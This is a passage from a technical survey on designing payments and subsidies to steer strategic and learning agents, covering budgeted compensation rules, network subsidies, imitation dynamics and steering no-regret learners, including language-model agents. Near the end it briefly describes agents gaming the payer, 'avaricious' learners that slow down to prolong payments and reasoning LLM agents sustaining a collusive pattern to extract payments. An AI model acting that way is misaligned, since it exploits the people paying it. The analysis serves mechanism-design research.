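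Secret offers suit copies better because the payer makes the copies differ. Two identical agents with different labels have different information, even if they would reason identically from the same label. The labels must stay private, which is difficult because copies that share a memory or a message channel can easily reveal them. An agent with a high label also has to follow a long chain of reasoning about the labels below it. The payer can shorten this chain at modest cost by using fewer labels, since $m=3$ needs only four and achieves two thirds of the possible saving.

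A payer that doesn't know what its agents believe could try the cheaper subsidies first. If both agents stay out, it owes nothing and can then offer one of them the full 2. But agents that expect the better offer have a reason to wait for it.

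## Subsidies under a fixed budget in networks and populations

The schemes so far aim to bring about a given outcome for the least money. Many payers instead have a fixed budget and want to know how good an outcome it can buy. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Index, a scheme by the AI search company Parallel to pay publishers and other creators when AI agents use their work. A payer in this position can see who contributes, but not what contributing costs them.

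In their model, the payer has a budget $B$, and each agent $i$ decides whether to take part at a private cost $c_i$. If the agents in $S$ take part, the payer gets a value $v(S)$. Adding a participant never lowers this value, but the gain shrinks as more agents join. An agent's cost doesn't depend on who else takes part, so the agents affect one another only by competing for the budget.

### Paying each agent its marginal share

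The proposed rule pays each participant the budget times its marginal share of the total value:

$$p_i(S)=B\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

If three agents contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a total of 10, they get 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget. If two agents supply nearly the same data, losing either one alone would make little difference to the payer, so both get little. The payments add up to at most $B$.

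Splitting the budget equally would be simpler, but it can keep out the most valuable agent. Suppose the budget is 100 and ten agents who contribute almost nothing can take part at no cost to themselves. An eleventh agent whose cost is 10 would stay out, however valuable its work, because its share would be only 9.1. Under the marginal rule, it would get nearly the whole 100 if its work were valuable enough.

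Since each payment depends on who else takes part, agents might keep joining and leaving forever. The marginal rule prevents this if every cost is below $B$. Write $x_i=c_i/B$ for agent $i$'s cost as a fraction of the budget. Every profitable change then raises the quantity

$$\Phi(S)=v(S)\prod_{j\in S}(1-x_j).$$

Consider an agent $i$ outside $S$. It gains by joining if its payment would exceed its cost, which rearranges to

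$$v(S)<(1-x_i)\,v(S\cup\{i\}).$$

If we multiply each side by the factors $1-x_j$ of the existing participants, the left side becomes $\Phi(S)$ and the right side becomes $\Phi(S\cup\{i\})$, so $\Phi$ rises when agent $i$ joins. The same steps in reverse cover an agent that leaves, and a small addition to the argument covers groups with no value. There are only finitely many groups, so the changes must stop, and they can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. However, the number of changes can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

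### How much value the payer can lose

The usual measure of the loss is the price of anarchy, the best achievable value divided by the value of the worst equilibrium. Here the best achievable value, OPT, is that of the best group whose costs fit within the budget. Let $\lambda$ be the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most

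$$\frac{2-\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

1. Take an equilibrium $S$ and an agent outside it. Joining would not be profitable, so the agent would add at most $\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}v(S)$ to the value.
2. Now add to $S$ all the missing members of the best affordable group. Agents add less as the group grows, so together they add no more than the sum of these separate amounts.
3. The missing members' costs fit within the budget, so the $x_i$ total at most 1. Since none exceeds $\lambda$, the sum in step 2 is at most $\frac{1}{1-\lambda}v(S)$.
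4. OPT is therefore at most $v(S)$ plus this amount, which gives the bound.

If no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the bound is 2.11, so the payer gets at least 47% of OPT. The bound can't be improved for this rule. Suppose the budget is 100, one agent contributes 9 for free, and ten others each contribute 1 at a cost of 10. If only the free agent takes part, any other agent that joined would be paid a tenth of the budget, exactly its cost, so it has no reason to join. The payer gets a value of 9, although the budget could have covered all eleven agents, for a value of 19.

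Changing the rule wouldn't help much, because no deterministic rule that ignores costs and always has a pure equilibrium can guarantee a price of anarchy below 2. The reason is easiest to see for rules that pay equal contributors equally. Suppose the budget is 100 and twenty agents can contribute equally, ten at no cost and ten at a cost of 9.5 each. Once the ten agents with no cost have joined, an eleventh can get at most $100/11$, or about 9.1, which is less than its cost, so it stays out. The payer gets ten contributions, although its budget could cover the costs of all twenty.

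Paying equal contributors unequally doesn't avoid the problem. The argument starts from an equilibrium in which all agents have the same cost. If the participants' costs then drop to almost nothing, and the costs of some outsiders are set at or just above what the rule would pay them for joining, the same group is still an equilibrium because the rule can't respond to these changes. But the payer could now afford a group at least twice as large.

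The bound also weakens as individual costs approach the whole budget. A payer facing such costs can choose one of two rules at random and announce the choice before the agents decide. With probability one third, it gives the entire budget to the participant that would be most valuable alone. Otherwise, it uses the marginal rule. On average, this achieves at least a third of OPT if indifferent agents do what the payer prefers.

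These guarantees apply to agents that face a single yes-or-no choice. If agents choose among $m$ possible contributions in total, such as which videos to make, the best guarantee worsens in proportion to the logarithm of $m$. If some participants reduce the total value, a broad class of rules provides no guarantee.

### Why Shapley payments may never settle

Index estimates each source's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the participants could join. Dividing the budget in proportion to Shapley values always spends all of it. Anagnostides and colleagues found that this division does not guarantee a pure equilibrium here, although it does in many related problems.

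One of their counterexamples, scaled to a budget of 100, has four agents with costs of 25, 16.7, 20 and 33.3. Agent 3 always gains by taking part, but the other three keep switching between taking part and staying out in a repeating cycle.

| Taking part | Next change | Payment to that agent for taking part | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 joins | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 leaves | 24.4 | 25 |
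| 2, 3 | 4 joins | 34.2 | 33.3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 leaves | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| 3, 4 | 1 joins | 25.6 | 25 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 leaves | 32.7 | 33.3 |

The last change reproduces the first row. Under the marginal rule, the same agents settle on either 1 and 3, which gives the payer 87% of OPT, or 2 and 3, which gives 77%.

The missing equilibrium may not matter much if agents learn. If $\lambda$ is below one half, no-regret learners give the payer a long-run average value of at least $(1-2\lambda)/2$ times OPT under either rule. That is 40% of OPT if no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget. Agents can therefore keep joining and leaving under Shapley payments while the payer loses little of its guarantee.

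### When the payer knows the costs

A payer that knows each agent's cost of joining can choose a target group, promise each member its cost plus a small bonus, and promise everyone else nothing. Joining is then strictly dominant for members, and staying out is strictly dominant for outsiders with a positive cost, so exactly the target group joins, even if the agents are no-regret learners. The payer doesn't have to rank the agents, because none of them needs to know who else will join.

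In the example with eleven agents, the payer can get 18 instead of 9 by hiring nine of the costly agents for slightly more than 10 each and giving the free agent a token bonus. In general, if no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, a payer that sets aside 1% of its budget for bonuses can secure at least 89% of OPT.

This assumes that the payer can find the best group, which is NP-hard. Fast methods guarantee about 63% of the best value, which lowers the overall guarantee to 56%. That is still better than the 47% guaranteed without knowing the agents' costs, so a payer that deals with the same agents repeatedly has good reason to infer their costs from their behavior.

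### Subsidising a shared network

*Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies* (Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2011) studies users who each need a connection to a central node and who split the cost of each link equally with everyone else using it. The cheapest network that connects everyone may not be an equilibrium, because a user at the end of a long route might pay less by switching to a shortcut. The payer can discourage switching by subsidising links in the network it wants.

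Suppose ten users and the central node form a ring of eleven links, each of which costs 1. The cheapest network omits one of the two links at the centre, so that everyone connects along a single line. The user at the far end shares the link nearest the centre with nine others, the next with eight, and so on. It pays

$$\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac19+\cdots+\tfrac12+1=2.93,$$

although the missing link would connect it directly for 1.

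The payer has to bring this user's bill down to 1. A unit of subsidy saves the user a full unit on the last link, which nobody else uses, but only 0.1 on the link that all ten share. The payer should therefore start at the far end, covering all of the last three links and 38% of the one before them. The subsidy totals 3.38, or 34% of the network's cost.

As the ring grows, this share approaches $1/e$, about 37%. Augustine and colleagues prove that 37% is always enough to make the cheapest network an equilibrium when every node other than the centre has one user. If the payer must fund each link fully or not at all, some networks need 61%. These subsidies don't rule out other, worse equilibria.

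Paying users directly would be cheaper in this example. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, keeping users on the line costs the sum of what each could gain by leaving while the others stay. This is 1.93 for the user at the far end, 0.43 for its neighbour and nothing for the rest, a total of 2.36 compared with 3.38 for link subsidies. With 100 users the difference is much larger, 11.4 compared with 36.5, because link subsidies also go to many users who had no reason to leave. But the payer would have to observe each user's route and make promises that depend on everyone's choices.

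A computer can quickly find the smallest link subsidies that stabilise a given network. Choosing the best network for a given budget is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any cheapest network is stable without subsidies.

### Learning subsidies from similar games

A small subsidy can make a large difference. *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes* (Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma, 2024) gives an example in which two agents each own a component that works with probability 0.5. Repairing a component costs 0.3 and makes it certain to work. The system needs both components, and each agent loses 1 if the system fails. The table shows one agent's expected cost.

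| Own action | Other repairs | Other does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.75 |

This is a stag hunt with costs instead of gains. If one agent doesn't repair, repairing costs the other 0.05 more than not repairing. A subsidy just above 0.05 to one agent is therefore enough to make it repair whatever the other does, and the other then repairs too. Their joint cost, not counting the subsidy, falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

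Subsidies can also remove a reason to avoid information. Suppose instead that the components fail with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. The only equilibrium is then for both owners to repair, which costs each of them 0.3. If a free, public inspection finds that the first component is broken, there is also an equilibrium in which neither repairs, which costs each of them 1. The first component's owner might therefore prefer not to inspect it. A subsidy just above 0.2 for repairing the broken component removes this second equilibrium.

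In systems with many components, finding the smallest sufficient subsidy is NP-hard. A payer may also have to set the subsidy before it knows the details of a particular game. The incentives that matter can also change with conditions. In Li and colleagues' Manhattan study, the main source of conflict between the operators' interests and the city's changed with congestion.

Balcan and colleagues propose learning the subsidy from similar games, such as earlier infrastructure projects in comparable counties. If the games come from a common distribution, the number of examples the payer needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the games arrive one at a time in no predictable pattern, the payer can still do nearly as well on average as with the best fixed subsidy in hindsight, as long as repair costs meet a mild smoothness condition. The payer still has to solve the hard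 problem for the examples, but not for every new game.

### Populations that imitate success

Some agents may not calculate their best action at all. Their owners might simply copy whichever agents earn more. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, model a population of $N$ individuals that all play a two-action game with one another. An individual with average payoff $f_X$ copies one with average payoff $f_Y$ with probability

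$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_Y-f_X)}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the strength of selection. When $\beta$ is zero, individuals copy others with probability one half, regardless of payoffs. When $\beta$ is large, they almost always copy those who earn more than they do and almost never copy those who earn less.

The payer raises each cooperator's payoff by $\theta$ or lowers each defector's by $\theta$. Each reward costs the payer $\theta/a$ and each punishment $\theta/b$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how efficiently it can deliver them. Punishing therefore costs money here, whereas a fine brings money in. If $j$ individuals cooperate, the cost per generation is

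$$\frac{j\theta}{a}\ \text{for rewards},\qquad \frac{(N-j)\theta}{b}\ \text{for punishments},\qquad \min\left(\frac ja,\frac{N-j}{b}\right)\theta\ \text{for the cheaper of the two}.$$

All three have the same effect on behaviour, because imitation depends only on the difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs.

New behaviour appears rarely in the model, so nearly all the time either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. For cooperation to prevail at least a fraction $\omega$ of the time, the incentive has to satisfy

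$$\theta\ \ge\ \frac{1}{(N-1)\beta}\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}-\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the cooperators' payoff advantage over defectors, averaged over every possible mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma used above, $\Delta$ is negative. The table gives the smallest incentive that secures cooperation 90% of the time.

| Strength of selection $\beta$ | 10 individuals | 100 individuals |
|---|---|---|
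| 0.1 | 4.33 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.54 |

Weak selection makes imitation noisy, so the payer needs a larger incentive, especially in a small population. Duong and colleagues write that the minimum incentive for targets above 50% rises with the strength of selection, but according to their formula it falls.

In a very large population, the minimum approaches 1.5, halfway between the gain from defecting against a cooperator (2) and the gain from defecting against a defector (1). In the stag hunt, it approaches 1, which equals the global-game subsidy for each agent. Both calculations give equal weight to every possible level of cooperation among the other agents.

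### The total bill for rewards and punishments

Duong and colleagues also calculate the expected cost from the moment one individual adopts a new action until the population is uniform again. The table gives the values from their limiting formulas for ten individuals, with $a=b=1$.

| Case | Rewards | Punishments | Cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak selection | $283\theta$ | $283\theta$ | $129\theta$ |
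| Very strong selection, incentive large enough | $100\theta$ | $11.1\theta$ | $11.1\theta$ |
| Very strong selection, incentive too small | $11.1\theta$ | $100\theta$ | $11.1\theta$ |

Under strong selection, a large enough incentive keeps the population cooperative, and the typical disturbance is a single defector. In a population of ten, this disturbance lasts 11.1 generations on average, during which the payer must either reward nine cooperators or punish one defector. If the incentive is too small, the population consists of defectors and the typical disturbance is a single cooperator, so the payer must either reward one cooperator or punish nine defectors. For $N$ individuals, the costs of reward and punishment differ by a factor of $N-1$.

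A smaller incentive can therefore cost more in total. In the prisoner's dilemma with ten individuals and very strong selection, a punishment of 1 costs the payer 100 without establishing cooperation, while a punishment of 2.4 establishes it for about 27. Duong and colleagues likewise found, in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma under strong selection, that the total cost can rise, drop sharply and rise again as the incentive grows. The smallest incentive that meets the target is therefore not always the cheapest, and the payer has to search for the best one numerically.

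The calculation assumes that everyone interacts with everyone else and that the payer always knows how many individuals cooperate. It also leaves out what the payer spends while the population is uniform, which is most of the time. When all ten cooperate, rewards cost $10\theta$ in every generation and punishments cost nothing, so the advantage of punishing is larger than the table shows. A payer that can switch between the two pays nothing in any uniform population, because it can use rewards when everyone defects and punishments when everyone cooperates.

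## Steering agents that learn from repeated play

An agent that plays the same game many times can learn from its own results instead of copying others. The payer can then change its promised payments as the agents adapt. Zhang and colleagues ask how little the payer can spend if it knows only that the agents are no-regret learners.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the payer knows them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, shows that the payer can also learn them by paying. Before each round, the payer announces what it will pay each agent for each outcome. Payments can't be negative or exceed a cap. The target is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. As the number of rounds $T$ grows, each agent's average payment per round and the distance between the agents' play and the target must both approach zero. To measure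 the distance, Zhang and colleagues compare how often each outcome occurred with how often it should have, and add up the absolute differences. In a one-shot game played repeatedly, this is twice the share of rounds in which at least one agent deviated from the target.

The payer also knows a limit $R(T)$ on each agent's total regret, which grows more slowly than $T$. Regret is measured as a fraction of the full payoff range, including payments, so each round can add at most 1.

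Low regret alone does little to determine where the agents end up. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), play has no regret exactly when the frequencies of the outcomes form a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action throughout. In the stag hunt, agents meet this condition if they always both play Stag, always both play Hare, or switch together between the two. The payer therefore has to change the payoffs until only the target meets the condition.

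### Why no fixed budget is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that a payer with a fixed total budget can't guarantee success. Their proof uses a simple coordination game, but the argument also works for the stag hunt. Suppose the payer has 3,000 to spend and the agents' regret may grow as fast as $\sqrt T$.

1. If mutual Hare is still an equilibrium after the payer announces its promises, the agents play it. Neither could have done better alone, so their regret doesn't rise.
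2. If it is no longer an equilibrium, the payer must have promised one of the agents more than 3 for playing Stag alone. The agents then play exactly that outcome, and the payer owes more than 3.
3. The payer can afford this fewer than 1,000 times. Each time adds at most 1 to an agent's regret.
4. After a million rounds, the agents' regret may be as high as 1,000, so they can afford it too. Until then, they play any equilibrium of the game with the payments included, which adds no regret.

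From the millionth round on, the agents play Hare with fewer than 1,000 exceptions. A larger budget only delays this. The same argument shows that a budget also fails if it grows with $T$ but more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

These agents use up their permitted regret just to drain the payer's budget. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every no-regret learner, but it doesn't show that ordinary learning algorithms would behave this way, and some are much cheaper to steer.

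### The payment rule

If the budget may grow, the payer can start from the promises that make any pure equilibrium dominant at a price of zero and add a small bonus $\alpha$. An agent that plays its part in the target receives

$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if all the others play their parts,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if any of them strays,}\end{cases}$$

and an agent that strays receives nothing. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a compensation of 1 covers anything an agent could lose by playing its part when others don't. Let $\varepsilon=4nR(T)/T$, where $n$ is the number of agents. With $\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$, and $T$ large enough that $\alpha\le1$, the average payment to each agent and the distance from the target are both at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon$.

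1. Whatever the others do, an agent earns at least $\alpha$ more by playing its part than by doing anything else.
2. If agent $i$ strays in a share $\delta_i$ of rounds, its average regret is therefore at least $\alpha\delta_i$.
3. Payoffs and payments together never exceed $2+\alpha$, which is at most 3. In ordinary units, average regret is then at most $3R(T)/T$, which is less than $\varepsilon/n$. So $\delta_i\le\varepsilon/(n\alpha)$, and the shares for all the agents add up to at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$.
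4. The distance from the target is twice the share of rounds in which anyone strays, so it is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$.
5. Each agent receives at most $\alpha$ in every round, plus 1 in rounds when another agent strays. Its average payment is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon/\alpha$.
6. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$ makes both limits equal to $2\sqrt\varepsilon$.

A larger bonus would bring the agents to the target faster, but the payer would have to keep paying it after they got there. The table gives the limits for two agents whose regret is at most $\sqrt T$.

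| Rounds | Bonus | Limit on average payment per agent | Limit on total payment per agent | Largest share of rounds off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.28 | 0.57 | 5,700 | 28% |
| 1 million | 0.089 | 0.18 | 179,000 | 8.9% |
| 100 million | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million | 2.8% |

The upper bound on the average payment per round falls as $T^{-1/4}$, but the bound on the total rises as $T^{3/4}$, so playing a hundred times as many rounds raises the bound on the total about 32-fold. The actual payments are large too, because the payer owes the bonus whenever an agent does as intended. Over a million rounds, the bonus alone comes to at least 85,000 per agent. For learners with regret $\sqrt T$, the lowest total that works against all of them is between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{3/4}$.

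Whether the payments are worthwhile depends on how long the agents interact. If we divide the stag hunt's payoffs by 4 to fit the range from 0 to 1, each agent gains 0.25 per round by moving from mutual Hare to mutual Stag. The upper bound on the average payment falls below that gain only after about 262,000 rounds. The payer also has to know roughly the number of rounds, $T$, because the bonus depends on it.

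### Games with several moves

In many interactions, agents take turns and gain information as they play, so a strategy is a full plan that covers even situations that may never arise. If the payer can see these plans, it can still make the target dominant. It pays each agent a bonus, adjusts the agent's payoff to what it would have been if everyone else had followed the target, and adds a top-up so that no payment is negative.

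The average payment still falls as $T^{-1/4}$, but its upper bound is now $3|Z|\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end. With two agents and 100 possible endings, the guarantee holds only after 6.4 billion rounds. Even then, the upper bound on the average payment is 3, which is more than an agent can earn from the game. Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to improve these constants.

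The payer usually sees only the moves that the agents actually make. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this case, no constant cap on payments is enough to steer the agents in every game. Their counterexample is a stag hunt in which each of $n$ agents must choose Stag or Hare without knowing which of two situations it is in. With probability $n/(n+1)$, one randomly chosen agent acts alone and gets 0.5 from Hare and nothing from Stag. Otherwise, the agents hunt as a group, moving one after another from a random starting point. If anyone chooses Hare, the hunt ends and they all get nothing. If they all choose Stag, each gets 1.

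Suppose everyone plays Hare. An agent that switches to Stag loses 0.5 each time it is the only one playing Stag, and the payer can offset this loss in only two ways.

- It can pay the agent for choosing Stag when it acts alone. But this situation is just as common when everybody plays Stag, so the payer would have to keep paying forever.
- It can pay the agent for opening a group hunt with Stag when the next agent chooses Hare. This never happens once everybody plays Stag, so the payments would stop. But an agent opens a group hunt only $1/n$ times as often as it acts alone, so the payment has to be more than $n/2$.

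With 100 agents, the payer would have to offer more than 50 in a game where nobody earns more than 1. Any fixed cap on payments is too low for a large enough group, even if the agents have no regret. A payer that could see the agents' plans would avoid the problem by rewarding a lone Stag player only when the others planned to play Hare.

Steering is possible again if the cap can grow with $T$. The payer gives everybody a small bonus if all the moves follow the target. If somebody strays, it pays a large amount $P$ to each agent that didn't. The proof is harder than before because the target is not dominant, so each agent's incentive to follow it depends on how far the others have already converged. With $\varepsilon=R(T)/T$, the payer sets

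$$\alpha=4|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4},\qquad P=2|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{-1/4},$$

and the average payment is at most $8|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For learners with regret $\sqrt T$, this falls as $T^{-1/8}$ while $P$ grows as $T^{1/8}$. Cutting the limit by a factor of ten takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many in a one-shot game. For a game with only ten endings, the limit reaches 0.1 after about $1.7\times10^{19}$ rounds. The theorem proves that steering is possible in principle, but it gives no useful estimate of what steering costs.

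### Why mixed equilibria need advice

Payments alone can't reliably steer agents to a mixed equilibrium, in which they randomise. An agent randomises only if it is indifferent between its actions, and a bonus for one of them makes it choose that action every time. Without a bonus, the agents have no incentive to keep to the equilibrium's probabilities. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that a mixed equilibrium can never be stable and attracting for agents that learn by follow-the-regularized-leader, a large family of no-regret algorithms that favour actions with good past results.

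Zhang and colleagues prove the impossibility with two agents that each gain 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they don't. The payer wants them to randomise evenly, which is the worst equilibrium for them but becomes the best for the group if a third agent loses 10 whenever the first two match. In every round, the agents play an equilibrium of the game with the payments included, and they choose one in which nobody randomises if it exists. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the payer has to give each of them at least 2. To rule out every equilibrium without randomising, it has to promise large sums for outcomes that will then occur often. If it does neither, the agents match. The payer therefore either fails or pays a substantial amount per round indefinitely.

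The payer can avoid this by drawing the agents' actions itself and recommending them privately, as it can in a one-shot game. Following the recommendation is a single, non-random strategy, so the payer can reward it with the same rules as before. Advice also lets the payer steer agents to correlated equilibria and to the broader class of Bayes-correlated equilibria, in which it can reveal information that the agents lack.

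With advice, the payer doesn't have to know the best equilibrium beforehand, because it can run its own learning algorithm to search for it while steering. If the payer sees the agents' full strategies, the payments, the distance from the target and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink as $T^{-1/6}$. Zhang and colleagues extend this to one-shot games where the payer sees only actions, but leave open the case of games with several moves. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies large populations in a game the payer doesn't know. The payer must then reward exploration too, but the amount by which its total payments exceed those of a baseline that keeps the target stable grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

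### Experiments with learning algorithms

Because the guarantees are weak for games with several moves, Zhang and colleagues tested how well steering works in practice, using the rule for a payer that sees only the agents' moves.

| Game | Players | Learning algorithm | Payer's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt with several moves | Two hunters | Multiplicative weights | Best equilibrium for both |
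| Kuhn poker | Three players in a simplified poker game | CFR+ | Highest payoff for player 1 |
| Sheriff | A smuggler and a sheriff who bargain over a bribe | CFR+ | Highest total payoff |
| Ridesharing | Two drivers who compete for passengers | CFR+ | Highest total payoff |
| Battleship | Two players with 2×2 grids and two shots each | CFR+ | Highest total payoff |

Multiplicative weights raises the probability of choosing actions that have done well, and CFR+ is a no-regret algorithm designed for games with several moves. Without payments, learners that started at three of the four marked points in the stag hunt reached the worst equilibrium. Small payments that vanished over time steered them to the best equilibrium.

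In the other four games, the payer first computed the best equilibrium. It paid nothing for ten rounds, then adjusted the bonus according to how far the agents still were from the target. The agents reached the payer's objective in every game. In most cases, a constant $P$ of 8 or less brought them to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger compensation made them converge faster but cost more.

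So steering can work far better than the worst-case limits suggest. But the games were small, the payer knew them completely, and CFR+ satisfies the no-regret assumption by design. The experiments therefore don't show whether other kinds of agents would respond the same way.

### Do trained networks and language models fit the assumption?

The proof for one-shot games only requires an agent to learn to prefer an action that is always better by $\alpha$, which is a weaker condition than the full no-regret property. However, $\alpha$ is 0.089 in the million-round example, and an agent might not detect such a small advantage, or might keep experimenting anyway. A network whose weights stay fixed after training can't learn this preference unless it has some memory of earlier rounds.

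The assumption may also fail for networks that continue to train. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* that the assumption doesn't cover many popular policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour in small steps toward higher reward. They model agents whose next update depends only on their current behaviour and the current rewards, and train a separate algorithm to choose the payments. In one experiment, two image-processing networks with thousands of parameters learned a stag hunt on a grid. Both went for hares without payments, but they learned to hunt the stag with payments from an algorithm that could observe only their recent behaviour.

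In a simpler stag hunt, the total cost was measured over 500 learning steps. The agents learned at an average rate of either 0.7 or 1, and the payer had to bring them almost exactly to the target by the end.

| Payment strategy | Slower learners: success rate, total cost | Faster learners: success rate, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slower learners | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Designed for faster learners | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
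| Estimates the rate while paying | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

These totals are small for a game in which each agent can earn 5 per round. But the payer had a model of how the agents learn, with only one number unknown, whereas Zhang and colleagues' payer knows only that the agents' regret is limited. Agents can also learn in ways that exploit the payer. Huang and colleagues simulated "avaricious" agents that learn more slowly when the payments are high, which prolongs the payments. Raising the payments speeds up ordinary agents but can leave avaricious ones further from the target.

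The evidence on language models is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation. In each round, a model saw what every action would have earned in earlier rounds and chose probabilities for the next one. In the repeated games, which included the prisoner's dilemma and 100 random games with three or four players, regret mostly grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was often lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. But the results didn't rule out steadily growing regret in two harder tests, one where two options took turns being the bad one, with some noise, and another where an adversary always penalised whichever option the model favoured.

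Those failures matter less for steering than they might seem to, because the payer makes one action consistently better than the others, which the adversary tries to prevent. Training can also reduce regret. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own low-regret decisions. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) proved that training a very simple attention model to minimise regret can lead it to a known no-regret algorithm. They still describe regret minimisation as unsolved for off-the-shelf language models, although the tests they cite date from 2024 and 2025.

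More capable agents may violate the assumption for good reason. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copies its last move. Always cooperating earns the agent 3 per round but leaves it with an average regret of 2, because defecting against a cooperator would have earned 5. Always defecting earns about 1 per round, with no regret. Regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves would have stayed the same, even though this opponent would have copied the defection. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that existing alternatives that account for such reactions either don't apply to repeated games or are too hard to compute.

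*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) instead models language-model agents that infer one another's strategies, weigh future payoffs, and eventually play an equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Such agents could exploit the payment rule. In the congestion game with a fast and a slow provider, compensation equal to the full payoff range is 6 points. Suppose both agents use the fast provider in two rounds out of three and the slow one in the third. Before any bonus, agent 1 averages 6.67 and agent 2 averages 4.67, compared with 6 and 4 at the target, and the payer owes 6 in every round. No-regret learners would abandon this pattern because in each round one of them would do better by switching, but agents that expect retaliation for switching could sustain it. The smaller promises of 1 and 4 that deter collusion in the one-shot game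 also prevent this pattern.

### When the payments stop

Steering would cost much less if the payer could stop paying once the agents reached the target, but the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee that they would stay there. Two players in a stag hunt could go back to mutual Hare as soon as the payments ended and still have no regret.

Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) proved in *Survival of the strictest* that, under follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms, a common family of learning algorithms, an equilibrium is stable and attracting exactly when it is strict, meaning that any agent that deviates from it on its own does worse. This holds even if the agents get noisy feedback. Mutual Stag is strict, so learners that are close enough to it will probably stay without further payments. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium without payments,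 so the payer must keep paying to sustain it.

A rough calculation for the stag hunt shows how much the payer can save. Suppose two agents use multiplicative weights, a learning rule in this family, with the learning rate of 0.1 from Zhang and colleagues' stag hunt, and start out equally likely to play Stag or Hare. Without payments, they drift to Hare, because each has only a 50% chance of meeting a Stag player, below the 75% threshold. If the payer promises 3.1 to an agent that plays Stag alone, both agents play Stag 80% of the time after about 80 rounds, at an expected total cost of about 110. The payer can then stop, and the agents move on to mutual Stag without further payment. Mutual Stag earns them a combined 2 more per round than mutual Hare, which makes up for the payments in about 55 rounds. Agents that learn ten times more slowly take ten times as long to steer and cost ten times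 as much.

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) describes how to make a similar lasting change without payments when agents use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. If the designer makes the agents explore more than a critical amount and then lets exploration return to zero, the agents can settle on a better equilibrium and stay there. The total effort is finite, but the designer must control the agents' learning settings, which an outside payer usually can't do.

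## Steering agents whose goals are unknown

If the target is an equilibrium, the payment rule for no-regret learners requires little knowledge of the agents. In the stag hunt, a payer that knows only that payoffs lie between 0 and 4 can promise a lone Stag player 4.1 instead of 3.1, and it owes nothing once both agents play Stag. Not knowing the exact payoffs is more expensive when the payer has to pay at the target. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payer that knows only that payoffs lie between 0 and 5 has to offer each agent 5 for mutual cooperation, or 10 in total, although a total of 4 would be enough. The payer also can't tell which outcomes are equilibria, so it doesn't know which targets are cheap.

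A payer that doesn't know the agents' goals can learn about them by watching how the agents respond to payments. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues assume that the payer initially knows only who the agents are, which actions they have and the range of their payoffs. The agents can use any no-regret algorithm. The payer can learn only the differences between an agent's payoffs, because adding the same amount to all of them would not change the agent's behaviour. These differences are enough to determine the equilibria and the price of every outcome.

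### Why trial offers fail

Suppose an agent prefers action A to action B by an unknown amount. If the agent responds only to the current offer, we can estimate that amount by offering money for B, seeing whether the agent switches, and halving the range of possible amounts after each test. This method can fail with a no-regret learner, because its choices also depend on its past earnings.

Suppose one offer makes A better by 0.5 for 2,000 rounds, and the next makes B better by 0.5 for another 2,000. An agent that always chooses the better action earns 1,000 more than it would by sticking to either one. Its regret is then −1,000, so it can choose the worse action for the next 2,000 rounds and still have no regret. A payer that tested the agent in those rounds would draw the wrong conclusion.

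### A zero-sum game with the agent

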